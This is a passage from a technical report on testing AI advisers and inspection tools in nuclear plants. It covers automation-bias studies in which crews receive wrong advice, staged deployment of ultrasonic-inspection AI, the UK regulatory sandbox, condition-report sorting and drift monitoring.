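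Idaho National Laboratory later tested a more ambitious system with licensed crews. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes a display that highlights a suspect component, explains the suspected fault and opens the relevant procedure. A program from Argonne National Laboratory detects the faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the plant system. Two crews of three operators tried the display in August 2016, and a third crew from the same plant did so a year later.

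The two 2016 crews handled a fault that cut off the letdown line, which drains water from the reactor circuit. Each crew used three versions of the control board: the conventional one, a modern digital one, and one with the support system. The versions can only be compared loosely, because each crew met much the same fault three times and the fault developed differently on the version with the support system. Ulrich and colleagues thought six operators were too few for performance statistics, so they collected comments instead. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017), the conference paper on these crews, reports issues of style and design rather than error rates.

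In 2017, the researchers connected the fault-detection program to the simulator and introduced a small leak in the letdown line. The program flagged it within 18 seconds, whereas the plant's alarms would have taken 26 minutes. The program could not distinguish a break from a blockage, and it could locate the fault only to within a stretch of pipe. In another scenario, a pump seal leaked too slowly to set off any alarm. The program detected the fault within seconds, and the crew diagnosed it within two minutes by examining the pump's pressures.

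The 18 seconds measure only the software, not the crew. Such an early warning could still change the balance between following advice and checking it, because the crew would have many minutes to look for confirmation before it had to act. But there is also less evidence to confirm the warning at that stage, when no alarm has sounded and the readings have barely moved, so operators need to see trends.

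The operators liked the early warnings but suggested that the highlighted component could draw attention away from the most important reading, the reduced letdown flow. They also worried that when the system was wrong, the highlight would direct them away from the real fault. Ulrich and colleagues answer that operators can dismiss the warning, and that showing the component among its neighbours helps them judge whether the warning is plausible. However, the system does not identify the wrong fault in any of the scenarios they describe, so the study did not test these safeguards.

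The operators also wanted the display to show how the program reached its diagnosis, which designers call transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three full-scope simulator studies of transparency with licensed crews. In the first two, crews performed better with new displays that showed what the plant's local automation, such as controllers, interlocks and protection functions, was doing. In the third, a system carried out procedure steps by itself and dedicated displays showed its activity, but crews did not show the same benefit.

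The tube-rupture adviser falls somewhere between these cases because it controls nothing but does some of the reasoning the crew used to do. Its crew would have to assess an argument for why the model selected generator B, perhaps with dozens of alarms sounding, whereas a display showing which valve a controller has closed gives the crew a fact to use. A licensee therefore could not assume that the benefit found in the first two studies would carry over to the adviser.

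### A benefit that depended on the accident

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant, with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. One group worked with ordinary alarms, and a second had a system that filtered out the less important ones. A third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both of these plus an AI support system. The AI detected faults early, described the likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure suited to the situation. The researchers analysed data from 87 participants, with 21 to 23 in each group.

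Comparing the last two groups shows what the AI added.

| Scenario | Effect of adding AI support |
|---|---|
| Failed pressure control in a tank (low complexity) | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened |
| Failed nitrogen supply (medium complexity) | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, less serious consequences |
| Failed temperature control with a flood of alarms (high complexity) | More alarms acknowledged, but no other significant difference |

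In the first two scenarios, participants with AI support were much faster, but the two groups' failure rates were statistically indistinguishable. The AI did not significantly reduce the failure rate in the third scenario either. A nuclear licensee would value the added speed only if time was short.

In the third scenario, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The second group, whose alarm filter involved no AI advice, had significantly fewer failures than the first. Amazu and colleagues compared about thirty measures for each pair of groups, so one or two differences would probably look significant by chance, and this could be one of them. Still, the result suggests that a licensee should test an AI adviser against simpler control room improvements as well as against the existing control room.

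With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit in the third scenario. The safer reading is that it shows a clear gain in speed for simple faults but does not settle whether the advice helps in the hardest case. A tube rupture with several instruments out of service is most like that hardest case.

Abbas and colleagues used the same simulated plant to compare people with and without AI support (47 in total). Support improved performance and reduced workload, but they warn that it could lead people to rely on it too much and know less about the state of the plant. The scenarios varied the plant's faults but not the quality of the advice, so the study could not measure how much harm over-reliance does, which would require an experiment with deliberately wrong advice.

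### When the advice is wrong

Psychologists use the term automation bias for following automated advice, or assuming nothing is wrong when the system gives none, instead of checking the evidence. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared these two behaviors in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process with the help of a system that was right for several trials in a row. Then, without warning, it gave either no advice or wrong advice. A control group worked without the system.

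While the system worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and found the task easier. When the advice disappeared, they slowed down and became somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy far more. This is a reason for the tube-rupture adviser to leave the screen blank when the diagnosis is doubtful. Wickens and colleagues point out that the opposite seems to be true of simple alarms, because earlier studies found that false alarms disrupt people's use of them more than misses do. A licensee therefore should not base the adviser's threshold on its experience with alarms.

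*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) shows in more detail how people come to accept a wrong diagnosis. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a fault occurred, they had to identify it and order the right repair. One group had no aid, and the other three each had a different aid, which gave a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with recommended actions, or a diagnosis with actions that the system carried out once the student agreed.

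Every student trained for several hours and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told those with an aid that it was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid's first eighteen diagnoses were right, and the aided students ordered the correct repair nearly every time, while the students working by hand did so for about 91% of faults. The nineteenth diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it (36% to 50%, depending on the group). Only one of the 14 students working by hand got the same fault wrong.

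Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The simulator's records show that students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on the readings than they had when the aid was right, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking without seeing. A licensee that audits only whether operators opened the right screens would have passed these 11 students.

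These results also allow a rough estimate of when the aid does more good than harm. The aided students made almost no errors when the advice was right and erred 43% of the time when it was wrong. Without the aid, they would have erred about 9% of the time. The aid therefore reduces errors overall as long as it is wrong less than

0.09 / 0.43 = 21% of the time.

The adviser in the experiment was wrong in one of nineteen diagnoses, and on balance it helped, even though nearly half the students followed the wrong one. An adviser must be much more accurate to help people who make fewer mistakes on their own. If a full crew misdiagnosed only 1% of accidents and accepted wrong advice as readily as the students did, the adviser would have to be wrong less than about 2.3% of the time to help. This estimate treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that people would keep trusting an adviser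 that was often wrong.

Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments on similar simulators in which the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%. The 60% in the worked example is within that range, but a licensee has no basis for assuming any particular value for its own crews.

### Professionals and wrong advice

Licensed operators have far more training than students, and Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, concludes from reviews of this research that experts are generally less vulnerable to automation bias but not immune. Some of the evidence comes from a study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. Correct advice improved their decisions, but when the advice was wrong they did worse than pilots who had none, even though they could feel from the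 aircraft's behaviour that the advice did not fit. The effect was stronger when the system recommended an action as well as identifying the ice.

According to Stein, pilots in other cockpit simulations who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert later did. Operators' questionnaire answers about how they would treat bad advice are therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

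In the largest trial that Stein reports, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases, sometimes with the help of an AI model. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If these effects apply case by case and the gain is 2.9 points, the AI would have to be flawed in about one case in five to cancel its benefit, which is close to the limit for the students. In both experiments, a fairly good adviser helped on average, but each error did much more harm than each correct answer did good.

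The trial also tested whether explanations protect people from a biased model's errors. When the model explained its answers, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the 11.3-point fall without explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a related experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a map of the image areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the improvement from adding the map was not significant. In another experiment in the review, 118 non-experts understood and trusted one kind of explanation more than others, though more trust is an improvement only when the advice is right.

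The licensee therefore has little evidence that explanations help a supervisor reject a wrong diagnosis, however useful they are to developers.

### Remedies

The best evidence concerns training that exposes people to planted errors by the adviser. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 new students the most automated aid. Its first diagnosis was wrong for half of them. All the students then saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

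| Earlier experience | Followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No wrong diagnosis before | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One bad experience with the aid was associated with a much lower rate of acceptance, although both numbers, 2 and 9, are small. Students without that experience rated the aid as more and more trustworthy until it failed. Students who had seen it fail trusted it less at first and regained trust slowly, but their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over two hours, they opened 97% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others.

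There was no significant difference between five and twenty correct diagnoses, so the experiment does not show that people check less and less during a session. However, it lasted only hours, and a control room adviser might be right for years. The experiment also does not show how often crews would need to repeat the training.

Experiencing an aid's failures seems to matter more than being warned about them. Every student in both experiments knew that the aid could be wrong, and Stein reports that aviation training also works better when it includes deliberate failures. After the US Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people, an analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system's identification of targets. The crews' training had put too little emphasis on verifying targets independently.

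Planted failures could also make crews too suspicious. In the worked example, training that reduced the acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 15% would lower the joint error by 0.9 percentage points. If the same training made crews wrongly overrule 2% of correct diagnoses instead of 1%, it would add 0.98 points, more than cancelling the reduction, so trainers need to measure both kinds of error.

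If the supervisor records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the two diagnoses start out independent and any disagreement is visible. The argument for this order is strong, but there is little direct evidence. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan and then used AI support. Stein reports that accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in one patient group and from 63% to 80% in the other. This shows that people who have already decided can still benefit from advice. However, the trial did not compare them with doctors who saw the advice first, and some might have improved simply by thinking again.

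People may abandon a judgement even after recording it. Stein cites clinical studies in which 6% to 11% of consultations with an automated system led clinicians to change a correct answer to a wrong one. In a control room, the record would at least let a second person ask why the supervisor had changed the diagnosis. The procedure also takes time, which matters little when a leak develops over half an hour but much more when a generator is filling quickly.

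**Showing uncertainty.** Wickens and colleagues recommend that advisers show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain, but they did not test this. It can work only if the adviser's wrong answers tend to be the ones with low confidence. Suppose the adviser marks 10% of its diagnoses as doubtful, and these include three quarters of its errors. If the crew accepts 20% of the wrong diagnoses marked as doubtful and 60% of the other wrong ones, the joint error from accepting wrong diagnoses falls from 1.2% to 0.6%. But most of the diagnoses marked as doubtful are right. If the crew overrules 8% of those instead of 1%, the joint error from overruling correct diagnoses rises by 0.6 percentage points, which cancels the gain.

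This remedy also depends on the calibration and sensor tests, because a confident but wrong diagnosis gives the crew a reason to discount its own instruments.

**Personal accountability.** Stein also describes experiments in which people who felt personally accountable for their decisions followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer problems that the automation had not flagged. Requiring them only to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. Adding a signature box to a form may therefore achieve little. Making one named operator responsible for an independent diagnosis, and discussing that diagnosis after each exercise, is closer to what the experiments tested.

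A larger crew is no substitute. If two people each accept 60% of wrong advice and decide independently, both accept it 36% of the time. If the second follows the first, the figure stays at 60%. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. The same could apply to the engineer's separate diagnosis if it starts from the adviser's screen. (Slow document review raises related problems, which need different tests.)

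### A trial with licensed crews

The figures on how people handle wrong advice come from studies of students, pilots and clinicians, and the nuclear studies with licensed crews report hardly any error rates. The licensee needs a trial in which full licensed crews use their normal procedures on a full-scope simulator, with and without the adviser, and some of the advice is wrong.

It would need four kinds of run.

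| What the crew sees | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| No adviser | How often the crew errs unaided |
| A right diagnosis | Time saved, and how often the crew wrongly overrules it |
| A wrong diagnosis | How often the crew accepts it, and how long it takes to recover |
| A blank screen during a real fault | Whether the crew waits for advice or searches less |

Studies of AI advice can easily leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* lists as a limitation that its participants saw only correct advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial in which 22 doctors assessed 16 written cases. Half the doctors had an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which omitted the correct diagnosis in eight of the cases. Including so many wrong lists is an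 efficient way to measure the effect of bad advice, but people soon learn that such a list is often wrong, whereas a nuclear crew would be using an AI that had almost always been right.

The joint-error formula avoids this problem because testers do not have to reproduce the adviser's real error rate in the simulator. They can take that rate from the validation tests, measure separately how crews respond to right and wrong advice, and combine the results. Crews should know from the start that the adviser can be wrong, but not when it will be. They should first use it through months of ordinary training in which its advice is right. It should then give a wrong diagnosis in a session that looks like any other.

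The wrong diagnoses should be ones the adviser produced in testing, such as naming the wrong generator after a radiation monitor froze, because errors invented by the testers could be much easier to spot. Each crew should face a given accident only once, since it is easier the second time, and the testers should randomly choose which crews have the adviser for each accident.

Another constraint follows from Manzey and colleagues' results. Catching the adviser in an error changes how a crew treats later advice, so each crew can provide only one measurement of how people respond to a first failure. If three of a plant's six crews accept the wrong diagnosis, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. If 12 of 30 crews accept it, the range narrows to a useful 23% to 59%, but 30 crews would have to come from several plants. Later wrong diagnoses are still worth including because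 they show whether experiencing the first failure has made crews better at catching errors.

Half of the crews could record their own diagnosis before seeing the adviser's, which would directly test the effect of judging first. But the number of crews would again be small. If nine of 15 crews accepted the wrong diagnosis when they saw it immediately, and three of 15 did when they judged first, the difference would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

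Suppose the thirty crews also work through eight accidents each with right advice, and never wrongly overrule it. If those 240 runs were independent, the rate of wrong overruling would be below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. For an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time, the joint error at the upper end of both ranges would be

0.01 × 0.59 + 0.99 × 0.012 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

This would be only slightly better than crews that misdiagnosed 2% of accidents unaided. The runs would also not be fully independent, because each crew supplies eight of them. The best estimate is 0.4%, with crews accepting 40% of wrong advice and overruling no right advice. Most of the gap comes from uncertainty about how often crews overrule right advice, an error that is less dramatic than accepting wrong advice and easier to neglect when planning a trial.

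A trial of this size can detect a large difference in error rates on hard accidents, but not a small difference in overall error rates. Three of the five Halden crews missed the second leaking generator. If 60% of unaided crews miss it and only 20% of aided crews do, about 20 crews per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial should therefore include several accidents of this kind, along with ordinary ones to check that the adviser does not make easy diagnoses worse.

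The testers should record the final diagnosis, when the crew reached it, which readings it used, any change of mind and the state of the plant at the deadline. After the wrong diagnosis, they can stop the simulator and ask each operator what the key readings were, as Manzey and colleagues did. This separates crews that never looked at the readings from crews that looked but did not take them in. Better displays might help the first group, but the second already had the information on the screen and needs a different remedy.

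If the licensee also wants to drop the engineer's separate diagnosis, the trial has to include some crews who receive the wrong advice without the engineer present. Otherwise, the crew could appear to catch the adviser's errors when the engineer is the one catching them.

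## What trials and records from working sites show

Simulators leave out much of what happens at a working site, so a cautious licensee introduces AI in stages and drops its own checks only as real results come in. Inspection teams have taken this staged approach furthest, and AI that advises control room operators has no comparable record. At one Swedish plant, inspection analysts now rely on AI to choose which ultrasonic data they examine closely.

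### Introducing AI in stages

The cheapest stage is replay, in which the licensee runs the AI on recordings of past events or inspections. For the tube-rupture adviser, these would include unplanned shutdowns, start-ups and instrument failures. The licensee usually knows how each event turned out, and a wrong answer harms no one. EPRI, a research organisation for the electricity industry, suggests that utilities prepare for an outage (a shutdown for maintenance) by running EPRI's inspection AI on data from the previous one (EPRI, 2025). Replay is a fair test only if the AI was not trained on the recordings and receives them as it would have at the time, without later corrections.

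In shadow operation, the AI runs on live data, and the site records its output but does not use it for decisions. This exposes the AI to missing signals, delays and maintenance work, and lets the site measure how often it raises false alarms. Suppose twenty reactors each have one unplanned shutdown a year. After five years, the tube-rupture adviser would have processed 100 shutdowns. If it raised no false alarms during them, the licensees could claim with 95% confidence that it raises false alarms in fewer than 3% of shutdowns. They would learn almost nothing about how often it misses a rupture, because there would probably have been no ruptures.

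Next, staff can use the advice while still doing every check themselves. If they record their own answer before they see the AI's, the licensee can measure how often they accept wrong advice or overrule right advice. The licensee should start removing checks only after this stage, one at a time, beginning where an error would do the least harm.

| Stage | What to record | What should stop or reverse progress |
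|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Every answer, the confirmed outcome, gaps in the data | A miss on a confirmed serious event, or results much worse than in the original tests |
| Shadow operation | The time and content of each answer, the staff's own conclusion, the eventual finding | A missed event, or more false alarms than the agreed limit |
| Use with full human checking | Each person's answer before and after seeing the advice, and the time taken | Staff accepting wrong advice, or skipping checks that the procedure still requires |
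| Gradual removal of checks | Results of random rechecks and planted test cases, and changes to the plant or model | A serious miss in a recheck, signs of drift, or more errors than with the check in place |

The licensee should set the limits before each stage begins, so that they aren't adjusted to excuse a disappointing result. It also has to be able to return to the previous stage. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) warns that growing reliance on AI could affect staff skills. A site that has lost its experienced analysts cannot restore the check they provided just by changing the procedure.

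### Ultrasonic inspection of reactor heads

The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 small openings, called penetrations, for the tubes through which operators control the nuclear reaction. Heat and pressure can crack the metal there, so inspectors scan it with ultrasound. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the data from one lid to a strip four miles long, on which the signs of a possible flaw take up about a quarter of an inch. An analyst needs about 90 minutes to review the data from one penetration, so a whole lid takes 90 to 120 hours. The industry also requires a second, independent review.

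EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw developed an AI that screens the data and marks areas for analysts to examine. They trained it on field data from cancelled or decommissioned components, with artificial flaws added. *Tekoaly tarkastuksissa* (Virkkunen, 2025) gives the vendor's account of the history, as Virkkunen is Trueflaw's chief executive. The company built the model in 2020, and a year later the model found every flaw in a set of qualification data. Field trials in the US followed in 2022 and 2023, at a plant with a different owner and manufacturer.

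The trials ran separately from the formal inspections, so they were close to shadow operation, although analysts did try the tool and suggest improvements. EPRI, which developed the tool, reports that one trial cut the review from four days to about four hours. That figure does not measure the accuracy of the review.

On average, the AI flagged about 3% of the data. On the four-mile strip, that would be more than 600 feet when only a quarter of an inch matters, so nearly every flag would be false. This is tolerable because an analyst can dismiss a flag quickly, whereas a false tube-rupture alarm would interrupt a crew in an emergency. The number of real flaws in the other 97% matters more, but neither EPRI's guide nor its journal reports it for the trials.

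Pacific Northwest National Laboratory independently evaluated commercial inspection systems for the US regulator, the NRC. In results the NRC presented, one model missed some flaws, while another found them all but raised more false alarms. NRC (2025) describes such systems as nearly able to pass the US performance tests for head inspections.

### A formal qualification in Sweden

Swedish rules quoted in Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E* require inspection systems for reactor vessels and certain other components to pass a qualification showing that they detect flaws reliably. Vattenfall, which owns the Ringhals plant, wanted the AI to screen all the data before analysts saw any of it, so the inspection system had to pass two tests on mockups, metal sections with deliberately made flaws. Inspectors could study the mockups before the open test, but in the blind test they did not know where the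 flaws were.

The AI had to find every flaw in the blind samples before the analysts could begin their part of the test. It did, and the analysts then worked with the flagged areas marked and the full data available. EPRI Journal quotes an EPRI manager as saying that everyone who took the test with the AI passed. It does not give the number of flaws, so the strength of the evidence from the AI's perfect score is unclear. With 95% confidence, finding 10 out of 10 flaws would support a detection rate of at least 74%, and finding 29 out of 29 would support a rate of at least 90%.

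A 90% detection rate with 95% confidence is a common standard in inspection. According to *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), the result is normally given as a crack size, the smallest that inspectors can show they detect at that rate. To find it, testers use cracks of many sizes, record each as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve of detection probability against size.

An average detection rate can hide poor performance on some welds. A system that detects 99% of cracks of a given size in five welds out of six, but only 45% in the sixth, still averages 90%. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) therefore recommends considering a figure from the lower end of the range where safety is involved.

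Analysts used the AI in a qualified inspection at Ringhals in June 2025, which ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* describes as a first for ultrasonic inspection. They did not trust it initially and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and at the next outage they relied on it from the start.

This is the clearest case of a nuclear site giving AI advice more weight after using it, but the two outages add little evidence that the AI can detect flaws. EPRI Journal does not report how many real flaws the lids contained. If there were none, the full review could only have shown that the AI raised few enough false alarms to be useful. If there were two and the AI found both, its true detection rate could still have been as low as 22%. The mockups are still the main evidence that the AI finds flaws, and the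 analysts' confidence depended largely on data that contained none.

Plants can also use the tool without removing any existing checks. EPRI says trained staff need no qualification to use it as a backup to the normal inspection. A licensee could use it this way for several outages and review every disagreement between the tool and the normal inspection before deciding whether to let analysts skip any data.

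### The UK sandbox of 2026

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators examine a proposed technology together before anyone asks for permission to use it. ONR led one on AI from September 2025 to March 2026, with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, proposed using AI on weld radiographs. Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services proposed using it in work with radioactive waste. The testing company TÜV SÜD and the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy also contributed.

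The sandbox was a structured discussion, not a performance trial. In a series of workshops, participants drafted parts of mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements for the system are adequate, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would conflict with existing regulation. It adds that this finding rests on limited information and is not a formal regulatory position.

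One AI component would divide weld radiographs into clear and defective, and a second would separate acceptable defects from those that need action. A radiographer would review every film the AI classifies as having an actionable defect, but only samples of the rest. The companies aim to detect 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence.

Sampling the cleared films would be a weak safeguard against misses. Suppose 10,000 films include 100 with actionable defects, and the AI detects 90 of them. The other ten are among more than 9,000 cleared films. If the radiographer reviews a random 5% of these, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten.

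The developers train and test the models only on images of defects. Such a test can measure how often the models miss a defect or mistake one type for another, but not how often they would flag a sound weld. The licensee would also need that figure, because unnecessary reviews and repairs could use up the time saved.

**Radioactive waste.** The second use case covered two applications. In one, a camera films drops of waste sludge, and the AI measures how they deform to estimate the sludge's stiffness. It then advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If the AI characterises 80% of drops correctly and its errors are independent, it would meet the target in about 90% of sets. But the AI may well make the same error on drops of the same sludge under the same lighting, so using three drops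 could be little more reliable than using one. The training data do not exist yet, and the developers will probably create them on a test rig with materials of known stiffness.

In the other application, AI identifies particular items by sight so that staff can separate intermediate-level from low-level waste. It currently detects about 80% of these items. The existing manual process, which combines inspection with gamma radiation checks, has put no waste in the wrong category, and the companies want to work faster while maintaining that record. A separate gamma detector would check the items the AI selects and reveal any it had selected wrongly. To catch items the AI missed, the detector would also have to measure the remaining waste.

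### What the discussions concluded

Good manufacturing leaves few defective welds for a model to learn from. ONR wants developers to decide, when they first define the system, whether synthetic data or data from other uses are suitable substitutes.

It also recommends that the specification state the balance between misses and false alarms. In weld inspection, a false alarm causes extra work, while a miss leaves a defect in the plant that a later check has to catch. The right balance therefore depends on the later checks, and the licensee should set it again if one of them is removed.

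A company that moves a tool to a new use has to reassess the safety argument and validate the tool again. General lessons from the first use can speed this up, but they help less if people will rely on the AI more heavily in the new one. Research on weld inspection supports this caution. *Machine Learning for Ultrasonic Nondestructive Examination of Welding Defects* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Jacob, 2022) identified a need for common datasets to measure such models, and *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals* (2025) treats performance across different datasets as a separate research problem.

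ONR accepts that licensees can relax some controls as they gain experience. In waste sorting, for example, operators could start under strict controls, count misses and false alarms during early operation, and then remove any controls that proved unnecessarily burdensome. Designers may have to allow for this from the beginning, since a facility built around one set of checks can be hard to change.

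ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes an earlier pilot, in 2023, that also used workshops and mock safety cases. The pilot considered AI that helps judge the condition of plant structures and AI that guides robot arms handling radioactive material in a sealed box. The companies that took part in 2026 brought more detailed proposals for a narrower kind of AI, in which a fixed model performs one task.

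The 2023 group thought it impossible at the time to make a numerical claim about an AI component. It recommended assuming that the component will fail wherever a failure could have significant consequences. The numerical targets of 2026 do not contradict the group's view, because a company's target is not a claim that a regulator has accepted. But the recommendation is hard to combine with dropping a check, because a licensee that assumes the weld AI will always fail cannot let a radiographer skip the films the AI has cleared.

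The pilot's conclusions were also stricter for new uses, where licensees should assume that the old training data are inadequate unless they can show otherwise. They included a proposal to run AI in parallel with a fixed or different model during early use, with a warning that failures might still be hard to recognise.

### Sorting defect reports

Nuclear plant staff file condition reports on anything from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe, as Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes. Experienced colleagues then decide how serious each problem is and who should deal with it. One plant can produce 10,000 to 20,000 reports a year, according to *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%* by Jensen Hughes, a consultancy developing a tool for this work.

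In the best-known case, software from the US company Nuclearn processed 87% of more than 38,000 reports automatically. The earliest public account appears to be *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, by SJF Ventures, an investor in the company. SJF Ventures also claims savings of more than 5,600 hours and 99.95% accuracy, but it does not name the plant or explain how accuracy was measured. These figures are promotional until the plant or an independent reviewer confirms them.

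The time saved is at least plausible, because it averages about ten minutes for each of the roughly 33,000 automated reports, and Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* assumes that manual screening takes fifteen. The same page assumes that only about half of reports can bypass manual screening, so 87% may be unusually good.

The accuracy figure is weak evidence of safety. An accuracy of 99.95% would mean about 17 errors among the automated reports. These would matter little if they were all reports of broken chairs sent to the wrong department. But if only one report in 1,000 described a serious fault, there would be about 33 such reports, and 17 errors could mean that the software had missed half of them.

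Agreement with past human decisions also doesn't prove that a decision is correct. Jensen Hughes uses data on how employees classified earlier reports. If those employees underrated one in ten reports about slow valve leaks, a model that copied them would underrate the same reports and score 100%. A model that rated those reports correctly would score lower. EPRI lists better consistency among the benefits of automation, but consistent classifications can still be wrong.

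In a better test, several experienced reviewers would assess a random sample of reports without seeing the original decision or the AI's. The sample should include reports on which the two decisions agreed, because both could have made the same mistake. The plant could also check whether equipment in reports marked as minor later failed.

Checking the software's decisions need not use up all the time it saves. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 automated decisions are wrong, one reviewer would have to check 2,995 of them and find no errors. At ten minutes each, this would take about 500 hours, or 9% of the time SJF Ventures says the software saved. If three reviewers each checked the same decisions, it would take 27%. Even if they found no errors, up to 33 of all the automated decisions could be wrong, so the plant should check a larger share of reports about safety equipment.

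There is already pressure to remove human review. ScottMadden, a consultancy, argues that the important question is whether every report still needs to reach the screening committee. For safety equipment, the committee may be the only group that would notice several minor reports pointing to one serious fault, though skipping it may be reasonable for reports about office furniture.

### Monitoring for drift

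Drift is a change in the plant, its data or the model that makes earlier test results unreliable. EPRI and Trueflaw froze their model after qualification, so the version in use matches the approved one and always gives the same output for the same data. Freezing the model does not prevent drift caused by a worn probe or a new source of noise. The 2023 pilot lists ageing motors, lighting and temperature among the changes that could affect an AI system, and recommends separate monitoring that can put the system into a safe state.

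A licensee can track how often the AI raises a flag. Suppose the inspection AI normally flags 3% of images, or about 150 in a batch of 5,000. If the images were independent, the count would almost always fall between 114 and 186. Neighbouring images resemble each other, so the real range would be wider, but a count of 30 or 400 would still need an explanation. A low count could mean that the metal is in good condition or that the AI has stopped detecting flaws.

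Monitoring false alarms alone is not enough. A plant that monitored only the Hope Creek autoencoder's false alarms might not have noticed that the detector had trouble detecting clogged pump screens. The plant would also have needed to compare recent healthy data with the training data and test the detector on known faults.

Running stored recordings with known answers through the model shows whether the software still behaves as it did before. Scanning a test block with known flaws also checks the probe, the cables and the settings.

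### When a change calls for new evidence

ONR wants a proportionate assessment of whether a change affects the inputs, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. The licensee does not have to repeat all its tests after every change. The table shows how a licensee might apply this.

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New computer or operating software, same model | Identical answers on a stored set of recordings |
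| New probe, camera or lighting | Tests on physical samples with known answers, then a period of full human checking |
| Retrained model | A full test on unseen cases, plus every case that an earlier version got wrong |
| New plant, weld design or type of waste | A fresh safety argument and test data from the new use |
| Removal of a human check | A trial of people and AI working without that check |

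The last row is easy to overlook because the software stays the same, but the earlier results came from people and AI together, and the people now work differently.

Gradual changes are harder to handle, because no single one seems large enough to justify a new test. A licensee can compare current data with the data from the last full validation, rather than with last month's. It can also set a date by which it will repeat the tests even if nothing seems to have changed.

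### What operating records leave out

Years of trouble-free use may include very few cases in which the AI could have made a serious error. Processing a million images of undamaged metal, for example, does not show whether an inspection AI can find cracks. The record should therefore count real flaws and serious faults separately from routine cases.

Records also omit errors that nobody notices, and more errors go unnoticed as the licensee removes checks. Suppose an AI misses one flaw in twenty. While analysts review all the data, they find and record most of the missed flaws. Once they review only the areas the AI flags, it still misses one flaw in twenty, but almost none of those misses are recorded. The AI therefore appears to have improved at a time when the plant depends on it more.

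Random rechecks of unflagged data can reveal some of these misses, but real flaws are so rare that most rechecks will find nothing. The licensee can learn more by inserting recorded or artificial flaws into the data without telling the analysts, counting how many the AI and the analysts find, and removing the planted flaws before anyone completes the inspection report.

When an inspection finds a crack, the licensee can also re-examine the data from earlier outages to see whether the crack was already visible. If it was, and the AI did not flag it, the earlier result was a miss that the licensee's records had counted as a success.

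## How AI that reads and drafts safety documents is tested

A language model, a program that has learned to write from a large body of text, can answer in any words, whereas an inspection AI picks from a short list of answers, such as flaw or no flaw. Nuclear organisations use or are trying language models to search the rules, summarise past events, draft licence applications and help reviewers check them. Nobody has to act on the output within minutes, but an error in a safety document can last for years. For the tube rupture, the procedures depend on the time limit that the plant's safety report sets for the crew to isolate the damaged generator.

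An engineer who uses an AI assistant to find a report and then reads the report gives the tool little weight. Relying on the tool's summary instead, or dropping a second reviewer because an AI has checked the draft, gives it much more.

### How the errors differ

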